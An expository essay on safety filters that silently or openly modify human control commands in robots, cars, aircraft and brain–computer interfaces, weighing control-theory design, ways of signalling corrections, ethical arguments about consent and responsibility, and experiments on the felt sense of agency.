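# Silent and announced changes to human commands by safety systems

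## What a safety system changes, and how it can tell the person

A safety filter is a program that sits between a person's controls and a machine. It checks each command and changes only those that would lead to an unsafe state. For example, if a driver steers towards a car in the next lane, the filter might turn the road wheels less than the driver asked. If a technician pushes a robot's joystick fully forward when there is a wall ahead, the filter might limit the robot to two thirds of the speed the technician asked for.

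When a safety system changes a person's command without any signal, the change is a silent correction. An announced correction comes with a signal before, during or just after the change, which can be a light, a sound, a push on the control or an explanation. Designers have to choose between them, and it is not obvious which better respects the person's agency. Announcements can distract or confuse people, but silence can leave them trusting the machine or themselves for bad reasons, and living with changes they never agreed to. The answer depends partly on how big the changes are, how long they last, and whether the person's hand can feel them.

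### The smallest change that keeps the machine safe

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a filter as an automatic process that monitors a running system and modifies its intended action when that action could end in a catastrophic failure. The intended action can come from any source. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists human operators and control software too complex for engineers to verify among the possible sources. In either case, the filter takes in the machine's state and the desired command and outputs an actual command, without needing a model of what the person was trying to do.

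The safe set contains only those states from which some sequence of commands can keep the machine out of trouble from then on. The filter keeps the machine inside that set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but its state is unsafe because no brake can stop it in time.

Usually many commands would do so. The minimal-change rule picks the one closest to what the person asked for:

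minimise ‖u_human − u‖², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

Here u_human is the person's command and u is the command the filter sends. The function h measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the largest share of the remaining margin that the machine may use up in one time step. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to drivers in a racing simulator.

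In a simple example, a robot starts 1.0 m from a wall, each time step lasts 0.1 s, and the gap may shrink by at most 10% per step, so h is the gap and α is 0.1. At a speed of u metres per second, the robot closes 0.1 × u metres in one step. It may close at most 0.1 × the gap, so the speed cap in metres per second equals the gap in metres. If the operator commands 1.5 m/s at the start, the filter sends 1.0 m/s. One step later, the gap is 0.9 m and the cap is 0.9 m/s. If the operator keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the robot covers half the distance in about 0.7 s, and at 0.5 m the filter sends 0.5 m/s, a third of the commanded speed. The gap keeps shrinking by up to 10% per step but never reaches zero. The filter doesn't change a command of 0.4 m/s at either 1.0 m or 0.5 m, or a command to back away.

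The designer chose the 10% limit. If the designer had allowed 50% per step, the cap at 1.0 m would have been 5 m/s, and the operator's command of 1.5 m/s would have gone through unchanged. So a message reading "unsafe command" would be slightly false at that moment, because the command exceeded a margin the designer chose.

"Closest" can also be misleading. With a single speed to set, the rule takes the lower of the command and the cap. With several controls, the closest safe command depends on how the engineer scales the controls against each other. Oh and colleagues put steering, throttle and brake on normalised scales and measure the straight-line distance between the driver's inputs and the filtered ones. If a driver means to swerve round an obstacle and the filter adds some braking, the result is the closest safe input by this measure, but another safe input may fit the driver's plan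 better.

Other software may also change the person's command before it reaches the filter. Many robots blend the operator's input with a computer's suggestion, and a blend of two good commands can be a bad one. If one command steers left of a post and the other steers right, the blend can steer into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies its safety constraint after the blending. On such a robot, both the blending and the filter can change the operator's command, but a signal tied to the filter would report only the filter's change.

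### Early and partial, or late and total

The older alternative is a last-resort filter. It does nothing until the machine reaches the boundary of the safe set, and then it replaces the person's command entirely with a fallback, such as full braking.

Suppose the robot at the wall can change speed instantly. A last-resort filter leaves the operator's 1.5 m/s command unchanged for six steps, until the gap is down to 0.10 m. The next step would end inside the wall, so the filter takes over and stops the robot or reverses it. After the same 0.6 s, the minimal-change filter has the robot 0.53 m from the wall and moving at about 0.53 m/s. Real machines have momentum, so a filter has to act farther from the wall. If the robot can slow by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs half a metre to stop from 1.0 m/s, and a last-resort filter has to start braking at full strength at that distance.

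A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene leaves the person more freedom, but its corrections can be rough. Hsu and colleagues call a filter "least-restrictive" if it overrides only those actions that would take the machine straight out of the largest possible safe set. In a simulated example in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), a filter of this type avoided the obstacles but produced a jittery control signal that jumped to the limits of what the machine could do. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the switch between controllers. If the original controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter keeps flipping between two very different commands. This flipping, which engineers call chatter, wears out motors, and passengers dislike it. Solving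 for the closest safe command in every cycle gives a smoother correction, but it takes more computation and often means a smaller safe set, so the filter intervenes where a perfect last-resort filter would not.

Some systems deliberately intervene late. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would already have acted. To find that point, researchers had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and begin a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. For road vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)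 describes combining minimal-change filtering for small deviations with a full switch for critical cases where no adjustment of the normal plan would be safe.

The choice of filter affects disclosure because some interventions are easier to notice than others. A last-resort takeover is rare and violent, and a conscious person will notice it, even if they cannot tell what caused it. A minimal-change correction starts small, grows gradually and may last for seconds, which makes it gentler but much easier to miss. Engineers who smooth out the jolt remove the only signal that did not have to be designed.

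### Ways of telling

The operator at the wall could learn about the missing half metre per second in several ways.

| Option | At the wall | When | Channel | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | The stick is at 1.5 m/s, the robot rolls at 1.0 | Never | None | Only what the robot's motion gives away |
| Force on the stick | The stick pushes back, twice as hard at 0.5 m as at 1.0 m | During | Touch | That a change is happening, its direction and its size |
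| Arrow on a screen | An arrow points backwards and doubles in length by 0.5 m | During | Sight | The same |
| Sentence | "Slowed to 1.0 m/s: wall ahead" | During or just after | Sight or hearing | The change and the reason |
| Notice beforehand | "Near walls this robot limits its speed" | Before the drive | Training or manual | That changes can happen, and when |
| Log | Time, 1.5 commanded, 1.0 sent | Afterwards | Stored record | The exact size of each change |

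The notice given beforehand is a standing notice, which tells a person that the system may change commands and under what conditions. The others are event notices, which tell a person that a particular command is being changed or has been changed. A person can get one kind without the other. An operator who read the manual a year ago knows that the robot slows near walls but may not realize that it is slowing now. An operator who has never heard of the filter learns little from a flashing arrow except that something happened. A correction covered only by a standing notice is still silent, because nothing signals it when it occurs.

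Auto GCAS informs pilots both before and during flight. They learn about the system in training, and symbols on the head-up display, the glass panel in the pilot's line of sight, show what it is doing. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that the system notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and record data on every activation. Notices during flight can't inform a pilot who is unconscious. In May 2016 the system saved an F-16 student who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Cockpit warnings had sounded "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor was shouting over the radio. Only the training before the flight and the record after it could inform that student.

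Logs are hard to classify in this scheme. An operator who reads a log the next morning can learn which particular commands the system changed, but too late for a silent correction to count as an announced one. If only investigators open the log, the operator learns nothing from it, though it may matter a great deal for deciding who was responsible. The review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* mentions a proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box" for that purpose, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

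Touch is a popular channel for warnings about collisions. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 on systems that combine human and robot control, and found that designers often convey collision information through haptic feedback, meaning information given through touch. The usual recipe is simple. Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019), in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, had a computer work out the safe command closest to a drone pilot's own, and then pushed on the pilot's control with a force proportional to the difference:

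F = K × (u_safe − u_human)

When the pilot's command is safe, the difference is zero and the pilot feels nothing. Otherwise the force points towards the nearest safe command, so it conveys the direction and size of the difference without words. The force was only advice, and the drone still flew whatever the pilot commanded. Zhang and colleagues left the command unaltered because changing it might weaken people's understanding of how their actions map onto the robot's.

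Advice can fail, since a pilot can push through it and crash. Zhang and Tron (2024), in *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy*, therefore combine advice with a filter that changes the command. The pilot feels a force that reflects the gap between what they ordered and what the drone received. But the force also moves the pilot's hand, which changes the command and, in turn, the force. This loop can start to oscillate, so Zhang and Tron limit how strong the force can become. In one of their two designs, the computer works out the correction first and the force afterwards. In the other, it works out both together, and may choose a different correction to keep the force down.

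Pictures avoid the loop because an arrow does not push anyone's hand. In their Princeton racing study, Oh and colleagues drew arrows on the driver's screen, horizontal for steering and vertical for throttle and brake, with longer arrows for larger corrections. They left out sound because they thought it might distract the driver at speed. An arrow cannot show the reason for a correction. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* summarises a common interface design scheme with three levels of content: what the system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. For the robot, these might be "speed limited to 1.0 m/s", "wall 1.0 m ahead" and "limit falls to 0.5 m/s at half a metre". All three are useful, but the robot gets to half a metre from the wall in about 0.7 s, probably before the operator has finished reading. Unless the correction is slow, it is better to give reasons in training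 or in a conversation afterwards.

### Why some corrections reach the hand

Whether a correction is silent by default depends on what connects the control to the machine. In a conventional car, a steel column joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so if a lane-keeping motor turns the road wheels, the steering wheel turns in the driver's hands. By-wire control replaces the column with an electronic signal, so the computer can change the command without moving the steering wheel. If the driver holds the wheel at ten degrees and the computer sends six, the correction is silent unless the designer has added a motor, a light or a sound to signal it. The driver may still notice that the car is turning less than expected, but has to work out why.

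When a lane-keeping system moves the steering wheel, the driver feels the change as it happens and at the control it affects, unlike with a dashboard light. But the driver can't be sure of the cause from the tug alone, since a rut in the road or a gust of wind could also move the wheel.

The connection also determines whether the person or the system prevails when they disagree. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) divides assisted steering into two types on this basis. With a mechanical link, the driver feels the system's action and can overpower it with enough force. With a by-wire link, the computer can mix the driver's steering angle with its own in any proportion and can override the driver. Aircraft envelope protection, the software that keeps pilots' commands within aerodynamic and structural limits, raises the same question of final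 authority.

In cars, a driver who can feel a correction can usually also refuse it, which makes the two families hard to compare. If drivers prefer the mechanical version, they may like being told about the correction, or they may like being able to refuse it. Drone designs can separate the two features. Zhang and Tron's design lets the pilot feel a correction but not override it.

The word "transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. In interface design, a transparent system lets the user see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In haptics, a transparent system is one the user does not feel. A transparent exoskeleton follows the wearer's arm without resisting it, and a transparent remote-controlled robot lets the operator feel a distant object as if touching it directly. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* records both uses and calls the term a "suitcase-like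 word". A force that pushes back on the joystick near a wall makes the robot more transparent in the first sense but less transparent in the second.

### Feeling in control and being in control

"Agency" also covers two things. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Actual control is how far the outcome depends on the person's commands. Oh and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They examine both kinds by computing the distance between the driver's raw input and the input the car receives, and by asking drivers how much control they felt they had. For the robot, the difference between the two inputs is 0.5 m/s at one metre from the wall and 1.0 m/s at half a metre. This difference is a reasonable but rough stand-in for lost control. While the cap applies, pushing the stick from 1.2 to 1.5 has no effect, but easing it back to 0.4 still works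 normally.

Actual control and felt control can change independently. A smooth, silent filter might take away much of an operator's actual control without changing how much control they feel. Announcing the correction with an arrow on the screen takes away no more control, but it could make the operator feel less in charge by revealing the existing loss. A questionnaire about felt control therefore cannot measure how much control somebody had. A low score after an announced correction also does not prove that the announcement did harm, because the operator may have correctly judged that they had less control.

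Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about what state the automation is in. If the robot is sluggish near the wall and nothing shows that a filter is at work, the operator may conclude that the battery is low, which is a fairly harmless mistake. It is worse if someone has switched the filter off and the operator drives the robot at the wall, expecting it to slow down by itself as usual. An event notice can help in the first case, but the second requires a signal that shows whether the filter is on, even when it isn't changing any commands.

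Trust in a system is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability warrants. People can rely on a machine too little and switch off something that would have protected them, or too much and stop watching for its failures. Suppose the robot's sensors detect brick but miss glass. An operator who knows this, and who sees each correction as it happens, can learn where the filter works and where it does not. After twenty silent corrections, an operator may have learned only that the robot never hits anything, and may credit either the filter or their own driving. Either way, the operator has no reason to expect the filter to fail at a glass door.

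## Ethical arguments about consent, control and responsibility

A driver who never notices a safety filter will probably not complain about it. The lack of complaints could mean that the filter respects the driver's agency, or only that the driver doesn't know enough to object. Philosophers have argued about hidden influence mostly in other settings, such as cafeterias that put the fruit first and brain implants that finish people's sentences. Their arguments apply only partly to joysticks and steering wheels, because a filter changes what a person does without changing what the person wants.

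### The case for silence

The argument for silent correction has four premises:

1. The person wants to arrive safely. (Empirical)
2. The correction makes a safe arrival more likely. (Empirical)
3. A signal would distract the person or feel like a rebuke, without making the trip safer. (Empirical)
4. The way to respect a person's agency is to serve their goal at the lowest cost to them. (Ethical)

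If all four are true, the system should correct the command and keep quiet about it.

The first premise is true of most people on most trips. The second depends on the filter, because a filter whose sensors miss glass doesn't make anyone safer at a glass door. The third is about attention and feelings, and nobody can settle it by reflection.

The part about rebukes looks especially weak. A similar claim has come up in the debate over moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biological means to strengthen people's moral motivation. Crutchfield argues in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* that if such treatment ought to be compulsory, it should also be secret, partly because people who object to it would suffer from knowing about it. Austin-Eames (2023) replies in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* that other people might be glad to know, and that only research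 could show which effect is larger. Some drivers could likewise take an arrow on a dashboard as a rebuke, while others might find it reassuring.

### Serving the goal and replacing the means

The fourth premise is harder to defend. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without having seen a car in the blind spot. A filter that turns the road wheels less does what the driver would have done with better information. Now suppose the driver has seen the car and judged that there is room. The driver still wants to arrive safely and the filter makes the same correction, but it overrules the driver's judgement.

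*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) makes a similar distinction. A nudge steers people by changing how their choices are laid out, as when a school cafeteria puts healthy food early in the queue and at eye level. Bovens finds nudges less worrying when people would otherwise act from ignorance or weakness of will, because the nudge then makes their actions match what they want overall. He worries more about people like the driver who judged the gap, who know that most others regret a certain choice but are confident, perhaps correctly, that they themselves will not.

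A filter can also prevent a person from achieving their goal at all. If the technician wants to plug the robot from the earlier example into a wall-mounted charger, the filter will prevent that, because it never lets the robot touch the wall. The technician could switch to a docking mode if a signal showed why the robot had slowed.

*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) reviews brain–computer interfaces that turn brain activity into speech for people who cannot move or talk. It separates executory control, which covers whether the device says anything and what, from guidance control, which covers how the speech unfolds from moment to moment. For a driver, choosing to overtake is executory control and choosing the line past the other car is guidance control. A safety filter that changes a person's commands mostly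 reduces guidance control. This kind of control matters most when people have not fixed their goal in advance. In conversation, they often work out what they mean while talking, and someone steering a robot through a collapsed building may be working out the goal in the same way.

But replacing a person's input does not always take control away. One speech device in the review produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, and got roughly one word in four wrong. Some researchers therefore argue that using a language model to repair the signal brings the output closer to what the user meant. Similarly, a filter could bring a wheelchair's movement closer to what a user with a tremor intends by removing an unintended lurch towards the door frame. Oh and colleagues measured lost control in their racing simulator by the distance between raw input and final command. By that measure, removing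 the lurch would count as a loss of control.

The fourth premise is fairly convincing when the system corrects a slip, but weak when it overrules what the person meant to do. Usually only the person at the controls can tell which has happened, and they can't tell unless they know the system changed their command.

### The case for announcement

The rival argument also has four premises:

1. People who do not know that a system changed a command cannot contest the change, learn from it, withdraw their consent because of it or judge their own part in the result. (Conceptual)
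2. Being able to do these things is part of controlling one's own actions. (Ethical)
3. A signal gives people this knowledge in a form they can use. (Empirical)
4. The knowledge is worth the distraction. (Partly empirical, partly ethical)

From these it would follow that the system should signal every change as it happens.

That conclusion is too strong. Without a dashboard light at the moment of the change, a driver can still judge their own part in a crash from a log, or withdraw consent after finding out at the end of the month that the car changed 300 of their commands. Learning from a correction does require prompt notice, because a driver who discovers on Friday that the car corrected a lane change on Monday will hardly remember what they did with the wheel. A person who wants a different outcome, like the technician at the charger, also has to contest the change at once.

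The third premise may fail too. Drivers won't learn much from an arrow that indicates only "less steering" if they can't see what the filter was avoiding, and if they see twenty such arrows in a minute, they may learn to ignore them.

### Whether an unnoticed change leaves agency intact

Crutchfield goes furthest in defending secrecy, arguing that a secret programme harms autonomy less than an open one. He takes autonomy to require independence from outside influence and authenticity, which means that a person's thoughts and actions are their own. Secrecy does not affect independence, he argues, because the outside influence is the same whether or not people know about it. But it helps authenticity, because people who do not know about the treatment will more easily accept their new attitudes as their own.

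The point about independence is correct for a filter at the moment it acts, since the robot rolls at 1.0 m/s whether or not an arrow lights up. But an operator who knows about the cap can then back away, take another route or ask for a different setting. Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, made a similar objection, that people who know about the treatment can embrace or reject its effects. Crutchfield answered that if people could really reject the effects, the treatment would not work. That answer has some force for a drug that acts on desires, but little for a filter, since a driver can learn that the car limited a turn and change their plans without making the limit any less effective.

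Zambrano imagined an evil genius who secretly makes people's morals worse, and objected that the victims' new desires could hardly be their own. Crutchfield accepts that these desires would be as authentic as anyone else's, on the grounds that everything in our minds has outside causes. By that standard, a car maker that silently reduced drivers' acceleration to save on warranty repairs would leave their autonomy as intact as one that did it to save lives, provided nobody noticed. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the standard. As Austin-Eames says, ignorance of an intrusion merely deludes people into thinking they have more liberty.

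*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* distinguishes between experiencing something as an action and its really being one. Silent changes to a user's commands can preserve only the experience, though that may still be worth having. A beginner who feels in control of a wheelchair may practise longer and end up with more actual control. But this is an empirical bet, and the beginner might reasonably want to know that someone had made it on their behalf.

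A thought experiment gives better support for silent changes. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine a computer called the God Machine that monitors everyone's minds and, without anyone noticing, alters any decision to murder, torture or rape before the person can act on it. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they argue that such a mechanism takes no credit away from people who decide well by themselves. It never intervenes in their decisions, so they act for the same reasons as anyone else. Similarly, a person who stays in a room because they like it there stays freely, even if the door happens to be locked.

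This is a good argument about commands that a filter leaves unchanged. An operator who asks for 0.4 m/s near the wall deserves full credit for driving carefully, whatever the cap. The argument doesn't cover an operator who asks for 1.5 m/s and gets 1.0 m/s, because a silent filter can leave that operator believing they got the speed they asked for.

The philosopher John Harris, the God Machine's chief critic, argues in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than merely happening not to. He had also objected that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine blocks only the gravest wrongs, so people can still learn from lesser ones such as petty theft and tax evasion. The same reply works for a last-resort filter, which lets drivers make small mistakes. It works less well for a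 minimal-change filter, which designers could more easily keep silent and which may prevent near misses that drivers would have learned from.

### What consent in advance can cover

Hardly anyone wants a car to ask permission before each correction, so any consent has to come beforehand. Bovens distinguishes two kinds of openness about an influence. Under type interference transparency, a government announces that it will use a certain kind of technique. Under token interference transparency, people can recognise each use of it. A safety system can provide the first with a standing notice and the second with a notice each time it intervenes.

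Bovens uses subliminal images as his test case. Suppose a government wants people to eat better and inserts pictures of people happily eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Bovens thinks announcing the policy would not be enough, because voters who approved it could not tell whether the government had begun to insert advertisements for itself before the next election. He asks only that each nudge be recognisable in principle, so that a watchful person could spot it and alert others. He does not require a billboard next to the healthy snacks, because nudges tend to work best when people are unaware of them.

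This in-between condition is useful to designers because a correction can be discoverable without being signalled. A technician who knows how fast the robot should go at full stick can see that it is moving too slowly. But a driver who holds the wheel at ten degrees while the computer sends six may suspect worn tyres or a crosswind, and can't find the cause by paying closer attention. If the driver could call up a list of recent corrections on a screen, the system would come much closer to meeting Bovens's condition without flashing a warning during a lane change.

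His excuse for leaving out the billboard mostly does not hold for filters. Shoppers who recognize a nudge may stop following it, but a speed cap works just as well on drivers who know about it. Secrecy would help only if drivers who knew about the filter took more risks or fought the controls, and whether they do is an empirical question.

A record that only engineers and regulators can open would also not be enough. When Harris asked how anybody could challenge or review the God Machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested regular review by an elected assembly. Bovens considers a similar safeguard for subliminal images, in which watchdogs use special equipment to detect them, but decides that people also want to be able to unmask manipulation themselves. This matters particularly to a minority who never agreed to the policy. Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, describes a related fear among critics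 of nudging that inconspicuous influence is hard for individuals or democratic institutions to control. A car maker that can alter a filter by remote update has this kind of power over drivers who agreed to an earlier version.

A driver can consent in advance to corrections that the system does not signal, but only if the standing notice is specific. "This vehicle may adjust your inputs for your safety" sets almost no limit on what the driver is accepting. A better notice would read: "Near cyclists, this car may turn up to four degrees less than you steer. You will not feel it. You can switch this off with the button on the left. The system does not detect animals. The trip screen lists every correction." A driver who reads this knows when corrections happen, how large they can be, what the system misses, how to review individual corrections, and how to refuse them. If an update raised the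 limit from four degrees to eight, the driver would need to consent again.

Being able to refuse a correction matters as much as being told about it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may be able to resist a nudge even when it is not transparent. Similarly, a driver who mistakes a lane-keeping motor for a rut in the road can still hold the wheel against it. Conversely, a driver in a by-wire car might see every correction on a screen and be unable to refuse any of them. Notice is still valuable in that case because it tells people what is happening to them, but it does not amount to consent.

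### Who answers for an altered command

Suppose a driver steers ten degrees to avoid a cyclist. The safety filter wrongly detects a vehicle on the other side and reduces the steering to six degrees, and the driver's car hits the cyclist. A log would show that the driver's original command would have avoided the cyclist. Without the log, the driver may sincerely tell the police, "I did not steer hard enough."

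*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separates role responsibility, the duties someone has, from causal responsibility, their actual influence on the outcome. People have causal responsibility only if they have some control over the outcome. The driver had a duty to avoid the cyclist, but the filter removed the part of the steering that would have avoided him. Writers in this field use the term "responsibility gap" for the resulting difficulty in assessing the human's share. Silence creates a good part of the gap in this example, since the car holds the two numbers that would close it, ten and six, but does not disclose them.

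Silent correction is a worse problem for people who use brain–computer interfaces, because they can't check what they asked for by looking at their hand, as joystick users can. For example, a person might steer a wheelchair left by imagining a movement of the left hand. Software decodes the noisy brain signal, and an obstacle system then corrects the result. If the chair passes through a doorway, the user may have given the right command, or the obstacle system may have corrected a wrong one. If the chair clips a visitor's foot, the user may apologise for a lapse of concentration that never happened. Laboratory evidence that people claim credit for hidden help suggests that users also commonly mistake the system's successes for their own.

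*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the literature, reports disagreement about who is responsible for unintended movements. Some ethicists hold users responsible, much as the law holds people responsible for their cars or their dogs, and most researchers in one survey agreed that users are responsible for what they do through the device. Others treat unintended movements as flaws in the device. The comparison with dogs assumes that the owner knows the dog may act by itself and can restrain it. An owner who could not see the dog move would have a decent excuse. So even holding users responsible seems to require at least a standing notice that the device may act by itself.

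Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, discuss implants whose software shapes a user's words beyond the user's control. For them the pressing question is ownership, meaning whether the user sufficiently endorses the output. But people may endorse words because the words have already appeared. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user thinking "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" and warn that predictive software could shape how users think and see themselves in this way. Endorsement is better evidence of ownership if the user knew that the software had made a suggestion and could have rejected it.

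Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. When a human kept safely on course and a machine wrongly swerved, participants put most of the blame on the machine, as they did on a human who made the same mistake. When the human was about to hit the pedestrian and the machine failed to step in, they blamed the machine less. Its average score for blame and causal responsibility was 48.5, compared with 75.6 for a fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian. The difference between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five.

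Awad and colleagues conclude that juries could be too lenient on the makers of shared-control cars, and that federal rules may work better than lawsuits. Their participants knew from the stories exactly what each driver had done, but real jurors may not. After a silent correction, a wrong swerve by the machine can look like a wrong swerve by the human. Jurors would then lack the information that participants relied on when they judged fairly.

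### Emergencies, small corrections and people who want the risk

There is a strong case for silence during a sudden emergency, because a driver with half a second left cannot weigh a message. Bovens also notes that people have fewer qualms about nudges when the problem is urgent. But once the car has stopped, urgency no longer justifies silence. The driver then needs to know that the car braked and what it reacted to, especially if nothing was there.

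Constant small corrections are a harder case because no single one deserves a chime, but over a year they may do a large share of the steering. Bovens worries that repeated nudging could infantilise people by making them less able to run their own lives, and that a nudge that succeeds in the short term could fail in the long term. He insists that this is a difficult empirical question, because people who already take little responsibility may attract more paternalism. Drivers' skills could similarly fade, or never form, if a filter keeps correcting their mistakes. With a steady light showing that the filter is active and a summary after the trip, drivers would learn about the pattern of corrections without being interrupted hundreds of times. They would not learn much about any particular turn, so a learner may need a setting that gives more feedback than an expert's.

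Some people cannot switch the system off. Bovens sees little to object to when somebody chooses a partner knowing that the partner will nudge them, but a patient whose hospital supplies only one model of wheelchair has made no such choice. The ability to contest the settings must then partly replace consent, and the patient cannot contest settings they don't know about. Austin-Eames makes this point about compulsory treatment, arguing that people can dissent only from a programme they have heard of, and that openness lets them decide whether dissent is worth the penalty. A paralysed patient whose speech implant uses a language model may have to object to the model through the model itself, so it may be unclear whether the words express what the patient means. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that the same doubt affects medical consent given through such a device, and the stakes are highest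 when the decision is about life support.

The first premise of the case for silence is false, or at least incomplete, for a person who wanted to take the risk. The case then depends largely on who would get hurt. Persson and Savulescu justify the God Machine by the harm it prevents to victims, which also supports stopping a driver who wants to squeeze past a cyclist at 60 miles per hour, but not a stunt driver alone on a closed track. A silent correction would override the stunt driver's choice and hide that it had done so, so the driver would not know to look for another car.

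Preventing harm to others justifies overriding a driver's command, but it doesn't justify hiding the override. A car can block a command to speed past a school and notify the driver. Justifying secrecy would also require showing that drivers who knew about the filter would disable it and endanger other people. Crutchfield makes this kind of argument about compulsory treatment, which people can evade if they know about it. Austin-Eames responds by asking how many would. About 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so disguising it as a flu jab would have gained little and could have done catastrophic damage to trust if anyone had found out. With cars, a simpler remedy is to announce the filter and prevent drivers from turning it off.

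## Laboratory experiments on help that people do not notice

Some of the disagreement about silent correction is factual. Crutchfield's defence of secrecy, for example, assumes that people who do not know about an influence will accept its results as their own. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by letting people steer a dot or a robot arm while a computer changed some of their commands, then measuring how much control they felt they had. In some experiments, people overlooked the changes and felt more in control because of them, but in others they felt less in control even though the computer was helping.

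### Where the feeling of control comes from

Most of this research starts from the comparator model, which *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes. In this model, the brain uses each command to the muscles to predict what the person will see or feel next, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event. A mismatch weakens that feeling, and a large enough mismatch removes it. Researchers have used the model to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving their hands.

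The model suggests that when a driver turns the wheel by ten degrees and the car silently responds as if to six, the driver should feel less in control, but only if they can predict the car's response precisely enough to detect the difference.

People can also feel control without having sent any command. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had people stand still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and made a series of gestures. When participants heard each movement described beforehand, they reported some control over the helper's hands. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) explains such cases with cue integration, the theory that the brain combines signals from the body with outside clues, such as whether the task went well, and gives most weight to whichever are most reliable at the time.

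Experimenters measure the feeling of control in two main ways. The simpler one is to ask for a rating, as Oh and colleagues did with their racing drivers. The other uses intentional binding, in which people perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues measured binding with a small on-screen clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. Participants pressed a button, which caused a beep a quarter of a second later, and reported where the hand was at the press or at the beep. Compared with trials that had only a press or only a beep, the press seemed about 7 milliseconds later and the beep about 36 milliseconds earlier, for a total binding of 43 milliseconds. When participants caused the beep by tapping their own arm, the total was 109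 milliseconds. In a quicker version of the method, people estimate the gap between the action and the beep, and a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

Ratings record a considered judgement, while binding is meant to capture a more immediate feeling. Saito, Takahata and colleagues (2015) reported a mismatch between the two in *Discrepancy between explicit judgement of agency and implicit feeling of agency*, and Bergström et al. (2022) warn that the two kinds of measure may not relate to control in the same sense. Timing is also a problem. Limerick and colleagues note that in a simple button task, binding broke down once the gap between action and outcome exceeded 650 milliseconds, which is short compared with many corrections to a car or a robot.

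### Discarded key presses and higher ratings

Wen and colleagues asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each press of the right or left key turned the dot ten degrees clockwise or anticlockwise, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer obeyed every key press. In the other half, it ignored any press that would have turned the dot away from the square, as long as the dot was heading within 90 degrees of it. For example, if the dot was heading 30 degrees to the left of the square, pressing the right key worked and pressing the left key did nothing. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much control they had over the dot.

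The computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. At the two longer delays, participants finished faster with this help and gave higher ratings of control. Only one of the 17 noticed that the computer was ignoring many commands while the dot headed for the square. Wen and colleagues estimated that the help reduced participants' actual control by about 42%, even though they felt more in control.

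Wen and colleagues warned participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or not at all, but did not mention any help. This made the help easy to miss, because a participant whose key press did nothing could attribute this to the unreliable response they had been warned about, like the robot operator who blames a slow robot on a low battery.

At the shortest delay, the computer ignored nearly a third of the key presses, but the help changed neither finishing times nor ratings. This may be the most relevant result for safety filters, because a filter that prevents a crash the driver did not foresee also takes away control without visibly improving the driver's performance. With 17 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a small drop in ratings. The program also differed importantly from a safety filter because it knew where participants wanted to go and blocked commands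 that were merely inefficient.

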